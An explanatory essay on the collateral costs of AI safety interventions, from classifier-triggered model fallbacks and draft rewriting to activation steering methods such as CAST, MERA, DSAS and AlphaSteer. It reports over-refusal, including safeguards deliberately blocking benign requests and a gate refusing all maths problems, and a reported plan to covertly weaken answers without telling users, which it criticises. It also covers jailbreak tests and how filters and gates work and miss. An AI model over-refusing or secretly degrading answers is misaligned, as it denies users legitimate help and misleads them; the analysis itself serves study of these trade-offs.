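Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. When a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, Anthropic's own apps switched to an older, less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of simply refusing, and notified the user. Anthropic said at launch that this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. This figure can't be compared with the 0.05 per cent above, because a session can contain many requests and the new classifiers covered much broader topics.

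Many of these false positives were deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably benign requests that the classifiers block anyway. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A classifier added three weeks after launch flagged additional routine coding and debugging.

Refusals lowered scores mainly in a few subjects. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter *The Batch*, collected results from outside testers. On a broad set of tests by the firm Vals AI, Fable 5 scored 75.14 per cent when Opus 4.8 answered the flagged questions and 74.92 per cent when every refusal counted as a failure. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, counting refusals as failures lowered accuracy from 93.18 to 55.56 per cent. The filter had therefore flagged at least 37 per cent of the questions, and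 Opus 4.8 had answered nearly all of those correctly. On exam questions, a capable fallback model recovers most of the accuracy that refusals would lose.

The gap can be larger on work that needs the stronger model. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Fable 5.1 has stricter safeguards. In Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 per cent on the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0, and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 per cent. When the safeguards intervened on cybersecurity tasks, Opus 4.8 finished the work, and Anthropic says that such interventions probably lowered Fable 5.1's scores.

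Anthropic has since narrowed the filters. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that rewriting the biology constitution to spell out benign uses, then retraining the classifier, cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85 per cent. For cybersecurity, Anthropic expected about 60 per cent fewer interventions per session in its coding tool, Claude Code. Part of that reduction came from allowing Fable 5.1 to search for software vulnerabilities, which Fable 5 was not allowed to do. Fable 5.1's safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those on Claude Opus 5.

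A notice at least lets users discount a fallback answer or try again. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026) quotes Anthropic's plan at launch to make Claude less effective on requests about building frontier AI models, using altered prompts, steering vectors or fine-tuning, without telling the user. Ready objected that someone who got a bad answer couldn't tell whether the model was confused, the problem was unsolvable or a hidden restriction had taken effect. Willison (2026) reports that Anthropic estimated the plan would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, and that the company switched to a visible fallback to Opus 4.8 after an outcry.

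There might have been very few false positives, but not telling users that their answers had been made worse would have made those errors unusually harmful. Users who know that a tool sometimes gives deliberately worse answers have reason to doubt the untouched ones too.

### Rewriting drafts

A correction model takes a draft and produces a better version. If a long reply contains one insult, rewriting can keep the useful parts, whereas blocking would discard the whole reply. However, the correction model may also change drafts that were already acceptable.

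A rewriting model that sees every draft has to learn when to copy. Aligner, for example, is a correction model that was trained partly to copy good answers. But exact copying is hard for a model that writes one token at a time. If it reproduces each token correctly 99.9 per cent of the time, it will alter 18 per cent of 200-token replies. If 900 of 1,000 such drafts are already acceptable, it will needlessly alter about 163 of them, which is more than the 100 drafts that need fixing. Most of those edits might be harmless synonyms, but a single changed digit can ruin a recipe or a calculation.

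If a classifier screens the drafts first, the correction model receives only the flagged ones, so its copying errors can affect an acceptable draft only if the classifier flagged it by mistake. Training the correction model to copy is still useful, because it may then return a wrongly flagged draft unchanged.

Developers can also ask the original model to check and revise its own answer. This helps only if the model repairs wrong answers often enough to make up for the right ones it spoils. If it starts with accuracy z, spoils a share s of its right answers and fixes a share r of its wrong ones, its new accuracy is

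z · (1 − s) + (1 − z) · r

Revision therefore raises accuracy only when r/s is greater than z/(1 − z). A model that is right 90 per cent of the time has to fix wrong answers at more than nine times the rate at which it spoils right ones.

Suppose that a model spoils 5 per cent of its right answers and fixes 30 per cent of its wrong ones:

| Accuracy before revision | Right answers spoiled, per 1,000 questions | Wrong answers fixed, per 1,000 questions | Accuracy after revision |
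|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 25 | 150 | 62.5 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 45 | 30 | 88.5 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 49.5 | 3 | 94.35 per cent |

The same procedure helps a weak model and harms a strong one. Total accuracy also hides much of the collateral change. In the first row, accuracy rises by 12.5 points, but 25 people in every 1,000 lose a correct answer they would otherwise have received. A developer should count newly correct and newly incorrect answers separately. If a reliable check is available, such as a program's test suite, it is better to revise only the answers that fail it.

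### Judging a reply before it is finished

Chat systems usually display a reply as the model writes it, so filtering only after the reply is finished would delay the display. The output classifier in Sharma and colleagues' system predicts, at each token, whether the complete reply will be harmful. If its score crosses a threshold, the system stops the reply there.

Once the user has seen the beginning of a reply, the system has fewer ways to correct it. In the earlier example, half the replies that open with "Look" turn into insults, and resampling whole replies lowers the share of "Look" from 40 to 25 per cent. If the first word is already on the screen and the system redraws only the rest, the share stays at 40 per cent. This adds 0.054 nats of collateral change to the 0.223 nats needed to remove the insults. Stopping in mid-sentence is worse, because it leaves a fragment that the base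 model would almost never have produced as a finished reply.

Checking at every token also gives the filter more chances to make a mistake. If each token carried an independent one-in-100,000 chance of a false positive, the filter would stop about 0.1 per cent of acceptable 100-token replies and 2 per cent of acceptable 2,000-token replies.

Cunningham and colleagues reduce such errors by averaging the probe's logits over 16 tokens during training. Suppose one token gets a logit of 8, which means near-certain harm, while the 15 around it get −4. That token alone would stop the reply, but the average is −3.25, a probability of under 4 per cent, so the reply continues. In use, the system keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, which requires storing only one number.

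Another problem is that the training labels describe whole exchanges. Two replies might share a harmless opening before one of them becomes dangerous. Ordinary training would push the probe's prediction for that opening towards 50 per cent, because it appears equally often under both labels. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight each position's error by the exponential of its averaged logit, so a position with a logit of 2 counts about 400 times as much as one with −4. Scoring the shared opening as harmless then adds almost nothing to the training loss, while a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless reply adds a lot. This suits the way the filter is used, since a single flag blocks everything that follows. In tests on recorded attacks, averaging and weighting each helped, and the combination worked best.

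### Repeated checks in long tasks

An agent, a model that carries out a task through many actions, may have its outputs checked by a filter hundreds of times. With a false-positive rate of e per check and n independent checks, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is 0.05 per cent, this chance is 5 per cent over 100 checks and 39 per cent over 1,000.

Real errors cluster by topic rather than occurring independently, so most tasks should fare better than this formula suggests, and tasks in biology or security much worse. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the filters diverted about 35 per cent of Fable 5's tasks on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks. Fable 5 passed 22.8 per cent of the tasks it completed alone. The pass rate was 17.6 per cent on tasks where Opus 4.8 had taken over, though those tasks may also have been harder.

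The filter also has more text to check when the model works as an agent. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the checks on Fable models cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories. A paragraph in a downloaded document can trigger a switch to another model even if the user's request was harmless.

How long the substitute model stays in use after a flag then matters more than the flag itself. In Anthropic's apps, the conversation stays on the substitute until the user switches back. If a 1,000-step task had a 0.05 per cent false-positive rate per step and nobody switched back, the substitute would handle an average of 213 steps. If the original model resumed after each flagged step, the average would be half a step. But the original model can't always resume, because the flagged text may still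 be in the conversation, and Anthropic warns that this text can trigger the same safeguard again.

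## Fixed activation steering and its side effects

The simplest form of activation steering makes the same edit to every activation, regardless of the prompt or whether the reply would already be acceptable. A filter, by contrast, returns a passing draft exactly as the base model wrote it.

### Making a steering vector

The standard steering vector v is the average activation on desired examples minus the average on undesired ones. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, write the edit to each activation h at the chosen layer as

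h + α · v

where α is the steering strength.

Subtracting the averages leaves only what differs between the two sets of texts. If the polite examples also happen to be longer, the vector will encode some of the difference in length as well as politeness.

To build a steering vector, Ong and colleagues use about 50 pairs of prompts for each behaviour, with one prompt in each pair expressing the behaviour and the other suppressing it, and record the activation at the last token. Other researchers train a classifier to tell the two sets apart and use its weights as the vector. Researchers usually edit activations near the middle of the network, such as at layer 16 of 34.

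### No resting point

An activation's projection measures how far it lies along the direction of the steering vector. Suppose the projection averages −4 for rude replies and +4 for polite ones, so the vector is 8 units long. At a strength of 1, steering moves a typical rude activation to +4, the polite average. It also moves a typical polite activation to +12, which is 8 above that average. The added term doesn't depend on the activation h, so steering shifts activations that were already acceptable by the same amount as the rest.

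*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski et al., 2026) compared this fixed addition with two rules that edit an activation only if its projection falls below a threshold. The researchers instructed Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B to be dishonest or dismissive, then used steering to counteract the instruction. All three methods largely succeeded, but the fixed addition did the most damage to performance on other tasks. At the strengths selected as best for Llama, it lowered scores on MT-Bench, the general-knowledge test MMLU, and AlpacaEval, which compares answers to everyday requests. At higher strengths the scores collapsed. These benchmarks consist of ordinary questions, so the steering had little or nothing to correct.

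Fixed addition also made Llama repeat itself the most in long conversations. When the target was compassion, its replies became less coherent over ten turns.

### The effect on the next token

Taimeskhanov and colleagues analyse a simplified model in which the logits are a linear function of the activation. In that model, steering gives

q(x|u) ∝ p(x|u) · exp(α · M(x))

Here u is the text so far, x is a possible next token, and M(x) is the average log-probability of x after the desired examples minus its average after the undesired ones. Exact guidance also multiplies each token's probability by a factor, but when every continuation is acceptable, the factors are all equal and cancel. M(x) doesn't depend on u, so tokens keep their different scores even in such cases, for example partway through a soup recipe.

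For a small α, the divergence this causes at one token is approximately

½ · α² · Var(M)

where the variance is over the base model's next-token probabilities. Taimeskhanov and colleagues derive this as an increase in the model's average loss when it predicts text, and conclude that steering always makes overall performance worse. On a million tokens of web text, they found the predicted U-shaped curve, with its minimum at zero strength, in every model they tested.

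If a recipe could continue with "chop" or "slice" with equal probability, and the steering score of one word is 0.4 higher than the other's, steering at strength 1 raises the favoured word's probability to 60 per cent, a divergence of 0.020 nats. Strength 2 raises it to 69 per cent, and the divergence nearly quadruples to 0.074 nats. Over a hundred such choices, the divergence at strength 1 adds up to about 2 nats, nine times the divergence needed to remove every insult from the poem replies.

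The approximation also shows how much of the change is unnecessary on a mixed input. If each possible next token is either acceptable or not, a small increase d in the success rate z requires d²/(2z(1 − z)) nats. Steering increases the success rate by about α times the covariance between M and acceptability. The necessary fraction of the total change is then the squared correlation between M and acceptability. With a correlation of 0.5, only a quarter of the change is necessary. None of the change is necessary on a benign input, where every token is acceptable.

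In a real network, later layers process the edited activation, so the bias on each token varies with the text. But the method has no mechanism to remove the bias when the text is already acceptable.

### Side effects across 67 behaviours

Ong and colleagues measured how much steering one behaviour changes others. Their 67 behaviours range from empathy and humour to fixing bugs and refusing borderline requests. They made a vector for each behaviour, applied it at five strengths to 96 prompts, and sampled four replies per prompt and strength, for a total of about 128,000 replies per model. A larger language model then scored every reply on all 67 behaviours, mostly from 1 to 4.

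For each prompt, the researchers fitted a straight line relating the score to the steering strength, then averaged the slopes across prompts. These averages form a cross-effect matrix, with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one. To make the rows comparable, the researchers multiplied each slope by the range of strengths that kept the text fluent.

| | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
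|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviours that their own vector reliably changed | 52 | 52 | 47 |
| Tested pairs with a significant side effect, per cent | 33 | 49 | 50 |
| Side effects per steered behaviour | 22 | 32 | 33 |
| Median size of a significant side effect, in points | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Variation explained by the best similarity measure, per cent | 22 | 23 | 19 |
| Flagged forecasts with the right direction, per cent | 68 | 78 | 71 |

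Some side effects were much larger than the median. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards clear explanations of policy raised the score for initiative by 1.09 points, and steering towards minimal answers lowered the score for giving examples by 0.92. Random vectors at 7.5 times the normal strength changed scores by only about 0.007 points, so disturbing the network in an arbitrary direction doesn't explain the side effects.

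These sizes cover the full range from steering against a behaviour to steering towards it, so steering in only one direction should have roughly half the effect.

A single pattern accounts for about 64 per cent of the variation in the matrix. It runs from initiative, examples and step-by-step teaching at one end to short, punchy answers at the other, so many vectors made for different purposes also make the model say more or less. The scoring method doesn't explain this, because in unsteered replies the strongest pattern accounted for only 9 to 10 per cent of the variation. Adjusting the scores for reply length didn't remove the pattern either. But about half of the significant side effects stayed largely the same after the researchers subtracted the pattern.

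The main weakness is the judge. A second language model agreed closely with the judge's scores, but when one of the researchers rated replies, their rankings matched the judge's well enough to meet the study's standard on only four of 15 behaviours. The matrix also averages over prompts, so it doesn't measure how many replies changed. An average near zero could mean that steering did nothing, or that it raised some scores and lowered others.

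### Similar vectors, different side effects

Developers often check for side effects by measuring the cosine similarity between two steering vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For example, if a new vector is nearly at right angles to the refusal vector, they might assume that it won't affect refusals.

This check worked poorly. Cosine similarity explained at most 19 per cent of the variation in side effects, and the best of several refinements explained 23 per cent. Similarity to the refusal vector did not correlate positively with the measured effect on refusals.

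One reason is that side effects often depend on which of two behaviours is steered, so a symmetric measure such as similarity can't predict the effects in both directions. Among pairs where each behaviour significantly affected the other, 18 to 26 per cent had effects with opposite signs. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Perhaps a thorough answer has room for caveats, while a model that stresses its uncertainty attempts less.

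Ong and colleagues therefore built a forecast that treats the two behaviours differently, using only unsteered replies:

1. They recorded activations at the layer where steering would occur and at another layer four or five layers later.
2. They fitted a linear map W that predicts the later activation from the earlier one.
3. For each behaviour j, they fitted a probe r_j that predicts the judge's score from the later activation.
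4. To forecast how steering behaviour i would affect behaviour j, they applied W to the steering vector v_i and took the inner product of the result with r_j.

They then flagged the 10 per cent of forecasts with the largest predicted effects. The predicted direction was right in 68 to 78 per cent of these, compared with 50 to 58 per cent for always guessing the more common direction. However, the flagged forecasts covered only about a fifth of the largest side effects.

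The new forecast's advantage over cosine similarity is also uncertain. Cosine similarity predicted the direction correctly in 66 to 75 per cent of the cases it flagged, and the difference between the two methods was within the margin of error. The new forecast was better at ranking side effects, though, and it also works for behaviours that have no reliable steering vector. The best predictor of size alone was how much a behaviour usually changes when the model is steered towards something else, which a developer can learn only by steering the model many times.

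### Steering specificity

Goyal and Daumé measured specificity, meaning whether steering changes only its target. They tested five steering methods on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, aiming to reduce needless refusals.

The results on general abilities look reassuring. With a difference-of-averages vector, Llama-3.2-3B went from answering 68 per cent of harmless but alarming-sounding requests to all of them, while its accuracy on MMLU and on grade-school maths changed by one percentage point each. Only one of the 20 combinations of method and model significantly damaged general abilities. In that case, a vector trained directly on example answers cut Qwen2.5-7B's MMLU accuracy from 62 to 33 per cent.

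This is compatible with the widespread side effects in the cross-effect matrix, because a multiple-choice test doesn't measure whether a model has become wordier or volunteers more suggestions. The contrast with Herbster and colleagues is harder to explain, since they also used MMLU. Their vectors had to overcome an explicit instruction to misbehave, which probably required stronger steering. Goyal and Daumé also chose each strength using a score that penalised answering harmful requests, which ruled out strengths that made the model agree to everything.

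Steering a model for a harmless purpose, such as fewer needless refusals or tidier formatting, can also weaken its safety behaviour. Goyal and Daumé found this, as did Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) in *Steering Externalities*.

### Vectors much larger than natural changes

A steering vector might be fairly gentle if it reproduced the change that the model makes by itself when it behaves as desired. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, tested this on two simple tasks, putting verbs into the past tense with a Qwen model and translating English words into Spanish with a Llama model.

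Each prompt gave ten worked examples followed by a new word. In a second version, the researchers shuffled the answers among the examples, so the prompt no longer demonstrated the task. The natural change is the difference between the model's activations on the two versions at the chosen layer. The researchers then steered the model on the shuffled prompts with a function vector, which averages the outputs of selected parts of the network over many correct prompts.

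The table gives each effect as a share of the gain from copying in the correct prompt's activations at the chosen layer and every later one.

| | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Median length of the natural change | 2.74 | 0.78 |
| Length of the effective steering vector | 210.80 | 20.22 |
| Effect of the full vector | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Effect of the vector shrunk to the natural length | 0.007 | 0.017 |
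| Effect of copying in the natural activation at the chosen layer only | 0.014 | −0.015 |

The steering vectors that worked were 77 and 26 times as long as the natural change in activation, and they had almost no effect when scaled down to its length. Copying in the natural activation at one layer didn't work either. The model may normally spread the information over several layers, in which case a single edit has to be far larger to have the same effect. Fixed steering would still add the full vector to an activation that was already right.

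The benefit of a fixed steering vector isn't always specific to the task it was made for. In Llama, other vectors of the same length had little or no beneficial effect, but in Qwen, three of them worked at least as well as the intended one, including a vector made for a different task.

Shih and colleagues studied one task and one layer per model, chosen because steering worked well there, so the ratios may not be typical. Ong and colleagues instead measured the size of an edit relative to the average length of a whole activation. Their largest usable edits were at most 10 per cent of that length on the Gemma models, but 30 to 80 per cent on Qwen2.5-7B.

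### Choosing the strength

Activation steering can leave the behaviour unchanged if it is too weak and ruin the text if it is too strong. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) mapped the range between these extremes using 1.4 million steered replies, covering 150 target features, 50 prompts and three small models. For example, when the target was to include emojis and the question was what machine learning is, an understeered model gave a plain definition, a successfully steered one added a few emojis, and an oversteered one produced a long row of them.

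As the steering strength rose, the first kind of failure became rarer and the second more common, so the success rate rose and then fell. The success rate averaged only 11 to 23 per cent across all the strengths tested, depending on the model and method. That average includes many strengths no developer would choose, but it shows how narrow the useful range can be. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that personality traits were most visible at low to moderate strengths, while coherence and relevance fell steadily as strength increased.

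The analysis by Taimeskhanov and colleagues helps explain the decline. As α grows, the probability of most tokens rises to a peak and then falls, because probability concentrates on the few highest-scoring tokens. Networks also rescale their activations to a standard size between layers. Once the added vector is much larger than the original activation, rescaling leaves almost nothing of the original, and the output no longer depends on the prompt. When the researchers steered towards joy at a strength of 200, the most likely next tokens included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter".

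One suggested way to choose a steering strength is to find the highest strength at which the text doesn't visibly break down, then search below it for the strongest effect within a fixed limit on lost quality. The search has to be repeated for each steering vector. On Gemma-3-4B, the highest strength that kept the text fluent differed between behaviours by a factor of up to 7.5.

Even a well-chosen steering strength won't suit every prompt. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) cites earlier work in which a standard steering vector shifted behaviour the wrong way on 30 to 50 per cent of inputs. The paper attributes some of the damage to a few directions within the vector whose effect on the logits varies erratically between inputs.

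Fan and colleagues tried choosing a steering strength for each prompt. They trained a classifier to predict from the activations at the first few tokens whether a strength would work, then generated full replies only at the most promising strengths. With up to 20 full replies per prompt, this method found a workable strength about 98 per cent as often as trying every strength did, and generated 11 per cent as many tokens.

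They excluded prompts where the unsteered reply already had the desired feature, because its presence could not be attributed to steering. The right steering strength for those prompts is zero, so any fixed strength that works on the others is too high for them.

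## Activation steering that spares acceptable inputs

A fixed edit disturbs benign inputs because it applies to every input. Some methods add a gate that decides when to apply the edit, some construct an edit that shrinks to zero on benign activations, and some search for the smallest edit that still has the required effect. Others retrain the model to tolerate the edit. Nearly all of these methods learn from examples of what to leave alone, and many of their failures come from those examples.

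### A gate on the prompt

*Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) introduces conditional activation steering, or CAST. It uses one vector, v, to push the model towards refusal and another, c, to detect the prompts it should refuse. To build c for harmful requests, the researchers generated 4,050 harmful prompts in 45 categories and paired each with an ordinary instruction. They averaged the activations over all the tokens of each prompt, then used the direction along which these averages varied most across the whole collection as c.

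At a chosen layer, the gate measures how closely an activation h lines up with c, using the cosine similarity between h and its projection onto c. The edit is then

h + g · α · v

where α is the steering strength, and g is 1 if the similarity passes a threshold and 0 if it doesn't. A search over layers and thresholds finds the best setting. It also decides which side of the threshold counts as harmful, since in some layers harmful prompts have the lower similarity. Developers can combine several conditions, or reverse one to make a model refuse everything except legal questions.

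When the gate stays shut, the activations are exactly those of the base model, so steering has no effect on the output and any mistakes the base model makes remain. In one example, ungated steering made a small Qwen model refuse to name two countries that use the euro. With the gate, the model answered, but the first country it listed was the European Union, which is not a country.

CAST decides once per prompt whether to steer. Lee and colleagues describe a condition that text in the reply could also trigger, but according to *C-ΔΘ* (2026), the released code checks the condition only while the model processes the prompt. On a mixed input such as the parcel complaint, CAST therefore steers either every reply or none.

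The usual way of setting the threshold also favours steering too often. Both *C-ΔΘ* and *PatchBench* (2026), a benchmark of collateral damage, choose the setting with the highest F1 score, which is 2T/(2T + F + M), where T is the number of harmful prompts caught, F the number of benign prompts flagged and M the number of harmful prompts missed. Suppose a developer tests two thresholds on 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts. One catches 98 harmful prompts and flags five benign ones, for an F1 of 0.97. The other catches 90 and flags no benign prompts, for an F1 of 0.95. Choosing by F1 selects the first threshold, which would steer about five benign requests for every harmful one on a service where one request in 100 is harmful.

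Gate errors can make a steered model fail at a whole subject. *AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested CAST on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On XSTest, a set of safe questions that sound dangerous, CAST reduced the share answered by only 2 to 6 percentage points. But on two sets of maths problems, accuracy fell to zero on all three models, from between 44 and 96 per cent without steering. Sheng and colleagues attribute this to the gate, which they say misclassified the maths problems as malicious prompts. A threshold that separates harmful requests from everyday instructions may misclassify an unfamiliar kind of harmless prompt.

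A separate classifier can replace the similarity test. The probe that Stickland and colleagues finally used recognised 80 per cent of MT-Bench questions as safe, so steering still affected the other fifth. Llama Guard 2, a much larger classifier, recognised all of them but roughly doubled the memory needed. Both flagged only about two-thirds of the prompts in the researchers' test of harmful requests, partly because some requests were ambiguous. Compared with steering every prompt, gating made the models slightly less robust but much better at ordinary questions.

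### Stopping at the boundary

A gate can also set how far to move an activation. Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, describe a method called MERA that adds α · v with

α = max( 0, (λ − v·h) / |v|² )

The formula gives the smallest shift that moves an activation to the right side of a classifier's boundary, where v·h is at least λ. Adding α · v raises v·h by α|v|², so an activation that falls short needs α = (λ − v·h)/|v|², and one already on the right side needs no shift.

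In the earlier example, the steering vector was 8 units long, with rude activations averaging −4 along it and polite ones +4. With the boundary at zero, MERA moves a typical rude activation 4 units, to the boundary, and leaves a typical polite one unchanged, whereas fixed addition at strength 1 moved both by 8. But MERA still moves a polite activation at −1 by one unit, because it acts on the classifier's output rather than on the reply itself.

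The correction also repeats at every layer and token, and the effects can build up. Vogels and colleagues tested MERA on open-ended replies, including a test of whether it could make models answer harmful requests. On Gemma-2-2B, the perplexity of the text rose to 18.1, compared with 6.9 for a fixed vector, and one reply broke down into word fragments. On two Llama models, every reply that had met the target before steering missed it afterwards. The test put MERA at a disadvantage, because the researchers had calibrated λ on a spam-detection task and MERA's designers had built it mainly for classification. The results still show that a minimal correction at each step doesn't guarantee a small change in the finished reply.

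In-distribution steering, which Vogels and colleagues propose, aims for plausible text instead. It models the activations of prompts that already show the target behaviour, then chooses the largest α that keeps the steered activation within the range that covers 95 per cent of them. Suppose polite activations average +4 with a standard deviation of 1. The method would move both a rude activation at −4 and a polite one at +4 to about +6. This disturbs the polite activation less than fixed addition, which sends it to +12, but the method can still change activations that were already acceptable because it always uses the largest α the range allows.

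On open-ended text, the method steered most strongly on average in all six models tested, with perplexity far below MERA's and slightly above that of a weak fixed vector on most models. The main score was based on the net change in the share of acceptable replies, so it doesn't measure how many acceptable replies the method made unacceptable.

### A gate for each token

Dynamically scaled activation steering, or DSAS, adjusts the strength at every token. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues combine it with any existing edit T:

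(1 − g(h)) · h + g(h) · T(h)

When T adds a fixed vector, this is h + g(h) · α · v. The gate g(h) is a logistic regression with an output between 0 and 1. It learns to distinguish the undesired examples in the source set from the examples in the control set. The target set affects only the edit.

Nobody has labelled which words make a sentence toxic, so the researchers train the gate on activations averaged over each sentence, then apply it to individual tokens. Each set has only 32 sentences and each activation has thousands of numbers, so a classifier could separate the sets using features that differ only by chance. To limit this, the researchers compress the activations to five numbers before training the gate.

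In the toxicity experiment, a classifier scored replies to prompts designed to provoke toxic text. The researchers also measured perplexity on 20,000 Wikipedia sentences and accuracy on MMLU. For each method, the table shows the steering strength that gave the lowest toxicity while raising perplexity by no more than 5 per cent and lowering MMLU accuracy by no more than 3 per cent of its original value. LinEAS is a stronger method that learns a scaling factor and a shift for each number in the activation.

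| Toxicity / MMLU accuracy, per cent | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.5 / 60.8 | 18.5 / 53.1 | 29.4 / 74.2 |
| Fixed vector | 13.7 / 60.0 | 4.5 / 51.8 | 14.2 / 73.1 |
| Fixed vector with DSAS | 8.6 / 59.8 | 3.5 / 51.8 | 9.8 / 73.0 |
| LinEAS | 9.8 / 59.2 | 6.5 / 52.0 | 15.6 / 73.6 |
| LinEAS with DSAS | 4.0 / 59.5 | 2.3 / 51.6 | 12.8 / 73.8 |
| MERA | 13.2 / 59.3 | 4.6 / 52.2 | 15.3 / 72.1 |
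| CAST | 11.5 / 59.1 | 14.1 / 53.1 | 11.1 / 74.3 |

Adding DSAS to a fixed vector lowered toxicity on every model but left MMLU accuracy almost the same. This is largely because the researchers chose steering strengths that let each method do a fixed amount of damage, so DSAS could steer harder on the inputs that needed it. They also report that, across the full range of strengths, DSAS gave higher MMLU accuracy and lower perplexity at any given level of toxicity.

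CAST preserved ability better than DSAS on two models. On Qwen2.5-7B, it kept MMLU at its original level, with toxicity only slightly higher than that of the fixed vector with DSAS. On Gemma-2-2B, it barely changed MMLU or perplexity but removed only about a quarter of the toxicity, which suggests that its gate seldom activated steering.

In another test, the researchers steered a model away from bananas. The control sentences matched the banana sentences in structure but covered other subjects, so the gate had to learn the topic rather than the sentence pattern. When given the opening of a story about an old man in a forest, the model with a fixed vector switched to writing computer code. With DSAS at twice the strength, it continued the story, though in different words from the base model. The gate also worked in an image generator, where it blurred pictures of bananas and left most others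 nearly unchanged.

### Leaks and confident mistakes

A logistic gate gets close to zero but never reaches it, so DSAS makes some edit at every token. Under the earlier approximation for small edits, the divergence grows with the square of the steering strength. In the soup recipe example, a fixed vector at strength 1 caused about 2 nats of divergence across a hundred word choices. A gate that stayed at 0.02 throughout would reduce this to about 0.0008 nats.

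Opening a gate by mistake, even occasionally, can do more harm than a constant small leak. If a CAST gate wrongly opened on one recipe in a hundred, the average change would be 0.02 nats, 25 times as much as the leak causes, and all of it would fall on the user who asked for that recipe.

But leaks grow with the overall steering strength, which DSAS users often raise because the gate makes this seem safe. The researchers tested strengths up to 10. At strength 10, a gate value of 0.02 amounts to steering at strength 0.2, and the recipe's divergence rises to 0.08 nats.

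Leaks also grow if the gate can't separate the two sets. Its output then stays around 0.5, which applies half the edit to every input and causes about a quarter of the full divergence. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues present this as a strength, since the method falls back on ordinary steering when the classifier is useless. For benign inputs, it would be better to fall back on no steering. Their method can do this by skipping any layer where the classifier's accuracy is too low, and they used this option for the banana test but not for toxicity.

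Some methods deliberately allow a little steering on acceptable inputs. *Dr. No* (2026) steers models that answer questions about images so that they decline when the image doesn't contain the answer. Its gate has an adjustable minimum, and any value above zero applies a little steering to every question, including answerable ones.

One version of DSAS can also close the gate completely. It trains the gate and the edit together and replaces the logistic function with one that outputs exactly zero for any negative input. It needs an extra penalty on changes to the control activations. Without that penalty, nothing in the training objective kept the gate shut, and the strengths drifted towards 1 everywhere. On Qwen2.5-7B, this version reduced toxicity about as much as LinEAS with the ordinary gate and kept MMLU accuracy at 74.2 per cent, the same as without steering.

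### An edit that vanishes on benign activations

Sheng and colleagues do without a separate gate. Their method, AlphaSteer, computes the edit from the activation itself:

h + α · Dh

Here D is a matrix chosen so that Dh is close to zero for benign prompts and close to a refusal vector r for malicious ones. They construct it in four steps:

1. Collect the last-token activations of many benign prompts as the columns of a matrix B.
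2. Compute BBᵀ and split the activation space into its eigenvectors, a set of perpendicular directions. The eigenvalue of each direction u is the sum of (u·h)² over all the benign activations h. If it is zero, every term must be zero, so no benign activation has any component along u.
3. Build a projection matrix P that keeps only the components along those unused directions. These make up the null space, and Ph is zero for every benign activation in the sample.
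4. Set D = EP and choose E so that EPh is as close as possible to r for a sample of malicious activations.

The last step is ordinary least squares with a penalty on large matrices. If M holds the malicious activations and R holds a copy of r for each of them, the solution is

E = RMᵀP · (PMMᵀP + aP)⁺

where a sets the size of the penalty and ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse, which acts as an inverse even when the matrix doesn't have one. Whatever E turns out to be, D still gives zero on the benign sample, because P has already removed everything the benign activations contain.

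The researchers tested the method against seven kinds of jailbreak, prompts that trick a model into answering harmful requests. The table shows the share of attacks that failed, followed by the average score on four tests of usefulness: XSTest, two sets of maths problems and AlpacaEval.

| Attacks stopped / usefulness, per cent | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 48.0 / 67.1 | 20.6 / 77.6 | 24.7 / 63.8 |
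| Refusal vector on every prompt | 100.0 / 29.1 | 100.0 / 19.7 | 99.4 / 2.4 |
| CAST | 80.6 / 30.2 | 67.3 / 30.1 | 73.0 / 25.3 |
| AlphaSteer | 91.9 / 67.3 | 97.3 / 75.9 | 98.2 / 62.4 |

AlphaSteer stopped nearly as many attacks as the fixed refusal vector and lost less than two points of usefulness on every model. It was weakest against requests written in cipher, stopping only 63 per cent of them on Llama. Sheng and colleagues didn't test it on larger models or on models trained to reason at length.

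### Benign activations outside the sample

The guarantee covers only the directions in the benign sample, which a case with two dimensions makes clear. Suppose every benign activation in the sample lies along (1, 0). The unused direction is (0, 1), so P discards the first coordinate and keeps the second. If a malicious activation at (2, 1) should receive r, fitting without a penalty gives

Dh = (second coordinate of h) · r

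This maps (1, 0) to zero and (2, 1) to r, as intended. But if a benign prompt on a subject missing from the sample has the activation (1, 0.2), it receives 0.2r. The harm may be slight, because for a small edit, a fifth of the full strength causes about a twenty-fifth of the divergence. A prompt at (1, 0.8), however, would receive 0.8r, which is most of the refusal edit.

The formula is linear, so it has no threshold below which it does nothing, and it can change sign. An activation at (1, −0.2) receives −0.2r, which pushes the model away from refusing. This would probably be harmless for a recipe request but not for an unusual malicious prompt that also received a negative multiple of r.

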